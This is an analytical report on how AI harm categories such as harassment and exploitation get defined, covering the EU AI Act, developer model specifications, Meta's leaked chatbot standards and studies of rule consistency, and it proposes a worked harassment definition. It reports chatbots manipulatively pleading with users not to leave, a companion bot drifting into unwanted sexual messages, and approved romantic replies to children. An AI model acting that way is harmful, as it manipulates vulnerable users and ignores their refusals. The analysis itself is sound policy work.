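Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban is much closer to Goodin's view than to Wertheimer's, because a regulator needn't show an unfair price or even that anyone profited. The words "or the effect" also cover cases with no wrongdoer, so a company can't escape the ban by showing that the chatbot learned to plead by itself. But the ban requires significant harm, which most philosophers don't, so the hiker in the desert, who ended up better off, would have no case.

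A companion app that played on a twelve-year-old's attachment would clearly involve a listed vulnerability. It is less clear whether an adult's loneliness would count. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of a social or economic situation, and loneliness is common among people in every situation. A neighbouring ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques may suit adults better because it doesn't require them to belong to any group, though it too requires significant harm. In the experiments, the most effective message kept people for about 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. A regulator would need evidence of how months of such messages affect sleep, spending or friendships, which De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure.

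### When the AI system is the target

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations with users who are persistently harmful or abusive. The company explained in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. It also tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when it had the ability to.

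Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to end a chat when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one or edit earlier messages to continue the old one in a new branch.

Anthropic cites requests for sexual content involving children and for help with large-scale violence as examples of what Claude avoided. The obvious victims are other people. A user who spends an hour insulting Claude is doing something different, but the word "abusive" covers both. A complaint that a user "abused" an AI system could mean any of three things.

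The first is that the system itself was harmed. This is possible only if things can go well or badly for it, and Claude's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of that. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model would probably show an aversion to them whether or not it felt anything. Anthropic's argument holds despite this uncertainty because it depends on the precaution being a small burden. But if Claude can be harmed, the protection is weak, since a determined user can reopen the conversation by editing a message.

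The second claim is that cruelty to a chatbot damages the user's character. Kant thought that we owe animals nothing directly, but he argued that a man who is cruel to them becomes hard in his dealings with people. Kate Darling has applied similar reasoning to social robots. The argument applies even if the chatbot feels nothing, but it depends on whether the cruelty carries over to people, which is an empirical question. Many people who run over pedestrians in video games still drive considerately. Cruelty may be more likely to carry over when the target is a companion chatbot that answers in a human voice and remembers yesterday's conversation, or users may separate it from how they treat people just as easily.

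People sometimes confuse this with the claim that cruelty to a chatbot reveals a bad character. In one of the farewell experiments, a chatbot begged a participant not to leave, and the participant answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". That may reveal only irritation with a manipulative program. A user who creates a frightened character to torment it every evening is more concerning, though even then the cruelty could be a symptom rather than a cause.

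The third claim is only that the conduct falls under a rule. People speak of drug abuse and abuse of office without implying that the drug or the office suffers. A company can forbid "abusive" messages in the same sense because they waste resources, upset the staff who review them, or affect other customers. The effect on other customers can be serious. Luka fine-tuned one of Replika's models on users' feedback, and one reviewer suspected that other people's conversations had turned the chatbot into a pervert. If the reviewer was even partly right, some users' conduct toward the chatbot exposed others to sexual messages they had never wanted.

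These claims call for different rules. If the system can suffer, its treatment matters even in private role play. If the worry is the user's character, a warning or a suggestion to take a break might help more than ending the chat, since the user can open another. If "abuse" is a label for prohibited conduct, the company should give its customers a list of what it prohibits and avoid implying that there is a victim if it doesn't believe there is one.

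## Who should decide what a harm category means?

In 2019 the Nationals, an Australian political party, set out to stop companies from calling drinks made of oats, soya or almonds "milk". Milk production had fallen to a 21-year low, partly because shoppers were buying the alternatives (Podosky, 2021, *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*). The animal welfare group PETA wanted people to use "milk" only for plant-based drinks. Both sides knew what the cartons contained but disagreed about what "milk" should mean.

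Defining a harm category by its purpose raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide whose purpose it should serve. A user may want "harassment" to express what a chatbot put them through, while the company wants a category that helps its engineers find faults. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, point out that people can reasonably disagree about which goal a concept should serve and which concept would serve it best. Even people who share a goal can't be sure how others will use a new concept. For example, nationalist and antisemitic movements exploited Nietzsche's idea of the *Übermensch*, although he detested such movements.

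In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks why people should accept a concept that someone else has engineered. Greater precision is usually not reason enough, except in fields where people already want it. For example, a rule that harassment starts at the third refusal is precise, but its precision gives a user who has refused twice no reason to accept it.

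### Six candidates

| Who decides | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They can see how their systems behave, test a definition and change it within days | They benefit when a category leaves out what their own products do |
| Legislatures | They can hear from everyone concerned, and voters can remove them | They are slow, and a well-organised industry may supply the wording |
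| Courts | Judges hear both sides of a real dispute and have to give reasons | They see only the disputes that somebody can afford to bring |
| Affected groups | They know what happened and notice what existing categories miss | They disagree among themselves, and somebody has to choose who speaks for them |
| Standards bodies | Experts can agree on one wording, which makes results comparable | The companies under test may be members, and the public can't vote anyone out |
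| The public | Everybody has to live with the rules | Most people have never met the difficult cases, and a majority may overlook harm to a minority |

Who should decide depends on the decision. Affected people have the best claim to say whether a category is missing, because hermeneutical injustice occurs when others cannot understand what they went through. They have a weaker claim to set the penalty alone, because the accused also deserve a hearing.

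Defining a harm category involves some decisions that call for expertise and others that don't. In *Conceptual Domination* (2021), Shields gives the example of molecular cell biologists, who can fairly settle what "cell death" means without consulting outsiders. In a referendum on whether marriage includes same-sex couples, every voter is a peer. Writing instructions that two hundred annotators will apply consistently takes skill, but a benchmark team has no special expertise in whether it is wrong to ignore a refusal. A threshold such as "three refusals" involves that moral judgment, but it is easy to mistake for a technical detail.

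### Why it is hard to change what a word means

Philosophers have mostly worried that nobody can decide what words mean. They call the problem of getting people to use an improved concept the implementation problem. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that what a word refers to depends on past usage, on how speakers passed the word along, and on experts. Nobody knows all these facts, let alone controls them. He thinks even whole societies lack this control, but that people should still try. Podosky, in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?*, quotes his warning that well-meaning reformers may "end up causing harms they didn't intend".

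Steffen Koch is more hopeful and argues that a community can change meanings together over a long period. The success of the term "sexual harassment" partly supports him, since a small group introduced it. But introducing a new phrase is probably easier than changing the meaning of an old one.

Gibbons, in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*, describes how such efforts can backfire:

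- People misunderstand the new definition and pass on their misunderstanding.
- Opportunists exploit it. "Disinformation" is useful for picking out deliberate falsehoods, but politicians can also use it to discredit accurate reports. Once people notice, they stop trusting the word even when someone uses it properly.
- Reformers lose credibility. If someone calls it "trauma" when a speaker they dislike visits their campus, listeners may also dismiss that person's later claims, including ones they would otherwise have accepted.

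Gibbons thinks the riskiest approach is to give a new meaning to a word that most people still use in the old sense. Even people with good intentions face these risks. He concedes that doing nothing is sometimes worse. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* adds that other people often have incentives to obstruct a new definition, as the dairy industry did with "milk".

### Control inside an AI system

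A developer can avoid most of these difficulties inside its own system. It can tell its annotators that "harassment" includes any advance after a refusal, check their labels against the instructions, and replace annotators who ignore them. It can then train a classifier or a chatbot on the labels. The developer doesn't have to persuade the public first, and the annotators don't have to agree with the definition or use the word that way outside work. The annotators and the model will still make mistakes.

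Queloz and Bieber note that some professions already have this kind of control. The World Health Organization, for example, publishes and revises the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which doctors, insurers and regulators use to coordinate. Societies could build similar institutions for every area of life, but Queloz and Bieber give two reasons why they shouldn't.

One reason not to give a government the power to change everyone's concepts comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that a liberal society should above all prevent the powerful from abusing the weak. Even if good people first held this power and used it to improve concepts, worse people could later take it. The other reason is that democratic government needs the consent of the governed. A "Ministry of Conceptual Engineering" could reshape people's idea of legitimate government until whatever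 the government did counted as legitimate, and their consent would then no longer limit its power. Queloz and Bieber say the argument also applies to corporations.

A critic could reply that if concepts are hard to change, bad ones will survive, as the marital exemption for rape did in England. Queloz and Bieber answer that any new power over concepts would probably go to people who are already powerful and often benefit from the bad concepts. That is a good reason not to create such a power, but AI developers already have it. A company has to give its annotators some definition of harassment to train a harassment classifier, and it is choosing that definition even if it keeps last year's.

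Queloz and Bieber recommend three checks where such control exists, and these are the more useful part of their argument for developers. Those in charge should have power only within a narrow domain, say openly that they are changing a concept, and be accountable, for instance because members can vote them out.

An incident database can meet the first two fairly easily by covering one subject and publishing its definitions. A general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to one subject. If a user describes a colleague's behaviour and asks whether it was harassment, the chatbot's answer may bring the developer's definition into a dispute that has nothing to do with the developer. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, considers people who try to improve how others think by shaping their concepts without consulting them. A developer whose chatbot applied one definition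 of harassment without mentioning others would come close to this. The chatbot could instead explain that employers and courts define harassment differently, and ask which definition matters to the user.

Accountability is even harder to achieve. Dissatisfied customers can leave, though people attached to a companion chatbot may find that difficult. The colleague was never a customer, so doesn't have that option.

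### Definitions that serve whoever writes them

Shields criticises philosophers for assuming that everyone who argues about a concept is trying to find the best version of it. Some people engage in what Shields calls conceptual domination, using institutions to impose a definition because it serves their interests, whether or not it is a good one.

The Anti-Pyramid Promotional Scheme Act, a bill in the US Congress in 2017, is a good example. Members of a pyramid scheme make money mainly by recruiting others, so most of them lose money when the recruits run out. To tell such a scheme from a real business, American courts have looked at whether anyone outside it buys the product. The bill banned plans that paid people for recruitment rather than for sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the company's own sellers as ultimate users, so a company with no outside customers could have passed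 this test. Lobbyists for companies that sell through recruited members had helped to draft the bill. One of its sponsors, who had received donations from the industry, said it would help people recognise "a predatory scheme".

A harm policy could contain the same trick. A company might forbid its chatbot from making sexual advances after a refusal, but define refusal in an appendix as pressing a particular button. Few readers of the main rule would realise that typing "stop" didn't count as a refusal.

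Shields suggests four signs of domination: very poor reasoning, the use of authority to close the question, unwillingness to face qualified critics, and secrecy about interests. Several were present in August 2002, when Jay Bybee of the US Justice Department signed a memo on torture. Under the memo, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Officials settled this definition in private, and the memo omitted a case in which a court had upheld the convictions of law officers who waterboarded prisoners. Bybee later said he had acted in good faith. Shields accepts that he may have believed this, since people can be wrong about their own motives.

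Consultation doesn't rule out domination either. A manager can hold regular meetings with staff, listen carefully and then ignore everything they said.

Because Shields's definition of domination depends on motives, it misses part of the problem with AI. Under that definition, a benchmark team that sincerely wants the best definition of a harm but consults nobody isn't dominating anyone, yet users still have no say. Shields builds on the work of Iris Marion Young, who defined domination more broadly, as institutional conditions that prevent people from helping to determine what they do or the conditions under which they do it. Young's definition is more useful for harm taxonomies because outsiders can find out who took part in a company's decision much more easily than why the company made it.

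Marques (2020), in *Amelioration vs Perversion*, defines a perverted meaning in two ways. Under the causal definition, people pervert a word when they hijack it in a way that leaves others worse off, though the harm may not be apparent until later. Under the constitutive definition, a speaker appears to uphold the value a word conveys but undermines it by applying the word to something that doesn't fit. Soviet ballots, for example, listed one name for each office, but the state called the vote the "free expression of citizen will". A company would do something similar if it called a user's failure to close the app "consent" to sexual messages.

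The constitutive definition lets people object before any damage is done, but only when it is clear what the word should apply to. Someone who thinks sexual assault requires a body could call it a perversion to use the term for groping an avatar, while some victims would call it a perversion not to. Marques's recommendation of "defensive pessimism" is more helpful in such cases. It means expecting a revision to have bad consequences, trying to foresee them, and being ready to change course. For example, before publishing a definition, a benchmark team could ask someone to work out how a company might use it to lower its harm count without changing its chatbot.

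### Whether a new definition promotes justice

A definition can be legitimate and still achieve little. Podosky sets four conditions for conceptual engineering to promote social justice. People must be able to spread a new concept deliberately through a large community, change social categories by doing so, get others to adopt the concept for the right reasons, and do all this without causing harm.

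Podosky doubts that Cappelen's theory can meet these conditions, because it leaves people with little control over what words refer to. On Sarah Sawyer's theory, conceptual engineers bring a word into line with a subject matter that the concept already picks out. Podosky objects that people often can't tell when they have succeeded, especially with social kinds such as race. He thinks theories that focus on what a concept does for people, such as Haslanger's and Thomasson's, are the most promising.

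AI developers can largely meet the condition about control, at least within their own systems, but their methods make the condition about reasons harder to meet. Annotators apply a definition because it is their job, and a chatbot stops messaging a user who says "stop" because it was trained to. That is enough for a user who only wants the messages to end. But annotators who don't know why the category exists will have little to guide them in new kinds of cases.

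A category can also change the people it describes, which philosophers call a looping effect. If an app adds "harassment by the chatbot" to its complaint form, some users may realise for the first time that they have grounds to complain. Complaints would then rise even if the chatbot hadn't become worse. A company that rewarded managers for low complaint numbers would have a reason to leave the option out.

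### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, kept statements that had support across different groups of opinion, and turned them into a list of principles. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own list.

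Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well in language and mathematics. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used for Claude 3.

The exercise showed that ordinary people can write principles that work in training. It was less informative about harm categories, because participants voted on general statements and did not have to decide whether a particular chat log was harassment. Keeping only statements that different groups accept can also leave out definitions of harm, which are often controversial. The company also decided what to do with the results, as did OpenAI in 2025 when it compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and revised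 some passages.

The volunteers who tested the AIAAIC taxonomy worked more directly on definitions, because they classified real incidents. A developer could combine the two methods by asking a representative panel, together with people who have made complaints, to classify real conversations with the users' permission. The company would still make the final decision, but it could publish its reasons when it rejected the panel's majority view on a type of case, so that outsiders could see when it had done so. Open calls for accounts of harm, such as the British one on online image abuse, could supply cases that neither the company nor the panel had thought of.

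### One shared taxonomy or several

In *Digital harms*, Harris, Henry and colleagues propose a shared global taxonomy that would cover scams, harassment, deepfakes and much else. They want to base its definitions on injury and "ecological harm", and to use it for prevention and education as well as enforcement.

There is a good case for shared definitions, because abuse often crosses platforms and borders. Someone whose former partner harasses her on three apps may have to report it under three different sets of categories, and no company sees the whole pattern. Shared definitions would also make incident databases easier to compare, and make it harder for a company to choose whichever definition makes its product look safest.

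Part of the case for several taxonomies is that courts and incident databases need different things from a definition, and that ideas of harm vary from place to place. Hoffmann and Frase therefore left the definitions to their users. A single global list would also give whoever controlled it the kind of concentrated power that Queloz and Bieber fear.

Relying on a single global list can also delay the correction of a mistake, as happened in psychiatry. The ICD listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1990, when the World Health Assembly approved an edition without it. The American Psychiatric Association, which had its own manual, voted to remove the diagnosis in 1973 after protests by gay activists. If the association had depended on the global list, American patients might have waited another seventeen years. But a separate list can also preserve a mistake, as China's manual did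 by keeping the diagnosis until 2001.

It is safer for databases and platforms to share the facts of a case than a verdict on whether it was harassment. They could all record what the system did, whether and how the person objected, how often the conduct continued, and what harm the person reported. Each could then apply its own published definition of harassment to the same record. Researchers could compare totals by applying one definition to all the records, and critics could apply another to find cases the first left out.

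## How should a harm definition be written into a model's specification?

Once a developer has chosen a definition of harassment, it has to word the definition so that a model can apply it to new conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these documents mostly name harassment and abuse without defining them. The companies rely on examples, neighbouring rules or the model's judgement to settle what the words cover.

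### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, but a user-level rule gives way when the user, or the business that built the app, explicitly asks for something else. The ban on demeaning people for their race, religion, disability or similar characteristics is a root rule. The ban on abuse and harassment is only user-level, and OpenAI explains it with examples instead of a definition. If a user complains that a colleague types slowly, ChatGPT should sympathise without mocking the colleague. If a short, balding professor asks ChatGPT to roast him, refusing counts as a violation.

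The abuse rule doesn't specify whether permission has to come from the person asking or from the target. The professor is both, so the request is enough. But the wording lifts the ban for any explicit request that breaks no other principle. Suppose a schoolboy wants taunts about a classmate's cheap shoes. The root rule forbids the taunts in OpenAI's example, which are about a pupil being gay, but cheap shoes are not a protected characteristic. A model might well refuse anyway, since minimising harm is one of OpenAI's general principles.

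OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid customers from using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", which clearly covers the schoolboy. But the list applies to him, not to the model, and it doesn't define harassment.

OpenAI addresses the exploitation of lonely users under other names. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update to its model specification added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI has also committed not to optimise replies for revenue, or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user. These two provisions would cover much of what a companion chatbot does when it pleads with a user not to leave, without anyone first having to decide whether the pleading is exploitation.

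Later updates dealt mainly with age. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses sexualised or violent immersive role play, and in August 2026 it clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. Its notes on these updates mention no new definition of harassment or abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still described the abuse policy as a lower-authority policy that a request for a roast can override. Rules for particular situations protect people quickly, but the rules for teenagers do not protect an adult who has told a chatbot to stop.

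Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's constitution* (2026) is written primarily for Claude itself, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes it as a shift "from rigid rules to principle-based reasoning". It has a few hard constraints, one of which forbids Claude to generate child sexual abuse material under any circumstances. For most other mistreatment, it gives Claude considerations to weigh. Under the provision closest to harassment, Claude should ignore a business customer's instructions to demean users in ways the users would not want. Unlike OpenAI's wording, this makes the target's wishes decisive, but it doesn't explain what counts as a refusal.

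Archived versions of Anthropic's usage policy show how much the choice of verbs matters. In one, Anthropic told customers not to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". Read literally, that forbids a harsh but fair theatre review. The clauses on children differ more between versions. In one version, Anthropic prohibited content "related to grooming, pedophilia, and nudity", so the rule depended on what a text contained. Another version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists acts, including trafficking, sextortion and grooming, and mentions content designed to impersonate a minor. A friendly message from an adult posing as a fourteen-year-old contains nothing sexual, so it is much easier to prohibit under the version that lists acts. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, the latest version took effect on 12 November 2026, so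 these clauses may no longer be in force.

### Meta's examples

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The standards allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child but did not allow describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One of the approved sample replies admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, saying the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

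If that is true, the examples probably mattered more than the policies did. A contractor who has to label a reply, and finds nearly the same reply marked acceptable, will mark it acceptable too, even if another page contains a general ban on sexualising children. The examples also implied that a chatbot may romance a child if it avoids the language of desire, a rule hardly anyone would defend if it were stated outright. Anyone who had written down the ban's purpose, such as protecting children from grooming, could have seen that the sample replies conflicted with it. Reuters reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so people in all three groups had a chance to notice the conflict.

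Developers still need examples. OpenAI uses a small number of hard requests close to a boundary, and usually pairs an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one. This method is sound, but the Meta case suggests adding the reason beside each example so that a reviewer can check whether the two agree.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Louis Kaplow argued in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, while drivers and judges do it case by case for a standard. Writing a good rule takes effort, which is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

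If frequent situations justify their own rules, users reject a chatbot's sexual advances often enough to justify one. The rule "After the user types 'stop', send no more sexual messages" is easy to apply and check, but it fails when a user signals the same thing in words the rule didn't anticipate. A user who writes "my sister just walked in" would keep getting sexual messages.

A standard such as "treat users with respect" can cover this user. But two models, or the same model on two days, can apply it to a new case with opposite results, each defensible. Users then can't predict what the product will do, and outsiders can't show that the company broke its own rule.

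Courts can tolerate standards partly because judges publish their reasons, higher courts correct lower ones, and later courts follow earlier decisions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that developers who train models on written principles lack comparable safeguards, which makes vague wording riskier for them than for a legislature. OpenAI draws a similar comparison and concludes that a specification needs something like case law as well as a constitution.

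A developer can state the purpose of a harm definition as a standard and put rules under it for common cases. The purpose then guides the model in cases the rules don't cover. But the model could also use the purpose to justify breaking a rule, for instance by reasoning that a lonely user would benefit from one more affectionate message. For harassment, it seems safer for the model to use the purpose to protect people in cases the rules missed, but never to justify continuing after a clear refusal.

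### How consistently models apply written rules

He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about the same rule. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into plain rules and asked five open-weight models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of them.

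They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models how to interpret them, using twelve instructions adapted from the principles judges use. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was the highest, or nearly the highest, when the models had no instruction, though an instruction that helped with one rule might not help with another. Without instructions, the models generally leaned towards broad readings, but most read a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" narrowly. A developer who writes only "avoid harassment" therefore can't count on a broad reading.

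Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement dramatically. He and colleagues measured it as entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With logarithms to base 2 and a yes-or-no verdict, D is 0 when everyone agrees, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split evenly. The twelve interpreters were a single model given each of the twelve instructions in turn. A second model proposed new wordings, and those that lowered the disagreement were kept. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, cruelty and degrading treatment. The rewritten rule says that replies must "not promote or condone" them. Average disagreement over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

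Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the wordings impose different obligations. A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Since few ordinary conversations involve torture, much of the improvement may have come from making the rule very easy to satisfy. A harassment rule could have the same problem. Models would probably agree almost perfectly about "do not endorse harassment", but that rule would not cover a chatbot that harasses someone itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what a rule's writer intended.

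Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested a whole specification. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. One request was for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. After removing near-duplicates, they put about 300,000 requests to twelve models. They scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

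Three models, each from a different company, judged whether the replies of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five replies were non-compliant or ambiguous by majority verdict in 1.1% of cases. The figure was 5.1% in a sample on which the five models disagreed strongly, ranging from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. Five very different replies would normally include at least one acceptable one, so Zhang and colleagues take these failures as a sign of a problem in the Model Spec's text. They found, for example, that the instruction to assume the best of users conflicts with the safety rules when a request could serve either research or harm.

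The three judges also often disagreed with one another. Pairs of them gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and the overall kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge accepted the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, which a passage in OpenAI's specification allows. Another found that the model should have complied, because another passage directs models to transform text that users supply.

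The percentages are weak evidence about everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the requests to cause conflict. The models are also old. OpenAI retired four of the five from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled the fifth, o3, for retirement in August. In March 2026 it released its own test, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a measure of how well models follow the specification. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer policies.

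A model can comply closely with a poor definition of harm. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes, as a minimum, that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. A company could meet that minimum even if its definition of harassment left out everything its chatbot does to users.

Developers can also supply a definition when the model runs, instead of training the model on it. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that take a written policy and a message, classify the message under that policy, and output their reasoning. A company that widens its definition of harassment can apply the new one the same day, without relabelling thousands of examples.

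OpenAI tested the classifiers by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger classifier scored about 46%, compared with 43% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 29% for the general model it was built from. This measure is harsh, since a classifier that got each of five policies right 86% of the time would score only about 47% if its errors were independent. Still, OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex risks. OpenAI's user guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 words, so a definition written for these classifiers should be short.

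### Whether it helps to state the reason

There is some evidence that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works better than training it on example cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test raised scores on it but did not improve results on separate audits.

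Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since one method can generalise well even if many others don't.

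Neither shows that adding a sentence about purpose to a harassment policy will help a model classify new cases. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether models behaved badly, not whether they recognised a category. They also changed what the models learned in training, whereas a policy supplied at run time changes only the model's input. A developer could easily test the sentence by running the same unfamiliar cases with and without it.

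Stating a category's purpose would be useful even without that result, because people also read these documents. They need to know the purpose to recognize when an example contradicts it or a new case calls for different wording.

### A worked definition

The definition below is for a general-purpose chatbot that can also send messages on a user's behalf. Separate rules would protect children, who can't consent to sexual messages.

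| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To let people end unwanted sexual, hostile or intrusive treatment, and have it stay ended |
| Core | Do not direct sexual, insulting, threatening or intrusive messages at a person who, as far as you can tell, has refused them or would be expected by any reasonable person to refuse them. This applies to your own messages and to those you help others send. Nobody has to intend harm. |
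| Refusal | Words, a change of subject, a block or a setting can all be refusals. A refusal lasts until the person who made it withdraws it. |
| Permission | People may invite insults or sexual messages aimed at themselves. Nobody else can give permission for them, including the business that runs the app. |
| Hard cases | If "stop" may be a line in a role play, leave the scene and ask once. Without a clear yes, stop. If someone has asked for harsh treatment, keep to the subject they named. |
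| Exclusions | Criticism of a person's work or public conduct; proportionate demands that the recipient has a duty to answer; quoting, translating, labelling or writing fiction about harassment |
| Review | Reconsider the wording if trained reviewers disagree about more than one in five sampled cases of a kind, if users keep calling something harassment that falls outside it, or if the product gains a new way to reach people |

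The purpose of the harassment definition is to prevent unwanted treatment rather than contempt for a refusal, because a chatbot can impose unwanted treatment whether or not it feels anything. One drawback is that the definition doesn't cover a vicious remark about a former boss who will never see it. A developer who wants to forbid such remarks needs another rule.

The permission clause allows a roast for the professor but not for the schoolboy, because the schoolboy's classmate hasn't asked for one. The clause also means that the ban on harassment can't be a user-level rule in OpenAI's scheme, because the app's developer could then switch it off for everyone. The ban should be set at a level that neither users nor developers can override, with an exception when the target gives permission.

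The one-in-five figure is arbitrary. It only determines when people look at the wording again, so an error in it does less damage than an error in the core, but a developer should still publish the figure.

No definition written for a single model will cover the case where hundreds of agents each contact the same stranger once, because no agent has information about the others. The trigger about new ways of reaching people should at least prompt a review before a company releases such agents, though the remedy would probably be a limit on the platform that delivers the messages.

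### Three cases

A user tells the chatbot in a fitness app to be merciless about skipped workouts, and enjoys the result. One evening the chatbot starts mocking the user's weight. The user replies "not that, please", but the next morning it makes another joke about weight. The definition covers that joke, because the user invited mockery only of skipped workouts and the refusal still applied. The app's "merciless" setting doesn't excuse the joke either, since the company can't give permission on the user's behalf. The product has to carry refusals over from one session to the next, or the model can't comply.

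In another case, a man asks an assistant to write a warm apology to his former girlfriend and send it from a new number, since she has blocked the old one. A classifier that looks for insults or threats would not flag the apology. But the block counts as a refusal and the new number is a way around it, so the assistant should neither write nor send the message. If he hadn't mentioned the block, the assistant would have had no reason to decline.

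The case would be harder if he wanted to tell her that their child was in hospital. The exclusions don't cover this because it isn't a demand she has a duty to answer, yet almost nobody would want the assistant to refuse. A developer should add an exclusion for urgent news about someone's safety, without waiting for reviewers to disagree about more than one in five such cases.

Finally, a tenant whose boiler has been broken since October asks for help writing a sixth weekly letter to the landlord, who answered the fifth with "stop harassing me". The definition should allow the sixth letter, even though the letters are repeated and unwelcome, because the landlord has a duty to repair the boiler and one letter a week is a proportionate way to insist on it. The landlord's use of the word "harassing" doesn't change that. A rule against any message after a refusal would block the letter. The exclusion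 would no longer apply if the tenant asked instead for help sending a message every ten minutes through the night, or writing to the landlord's daughter at her school.

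## How should evaluations cope when a harm category is redefined?

When a benchmark team changes its definition of harassment, chatbots' scores will usually change even if their behavior doesn't. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the change needs to know how much of the difference comes from the chatbots and how much from the definition. This is hard to work out, partly because the definition affects a score at several points.

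### From a contested concept to a score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe four levels between a contested concept and a score. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

- The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
- The systematised concept is the definition a team chooses, together with the observable signs it will look for.
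- The measurement instruments are the labelling instructions, classifiers and scoring rules that put the definition into operation.
- The measurements are the labels and scores that result.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then lists signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Annotators count these signs in each reply, and the team adds up the counts.

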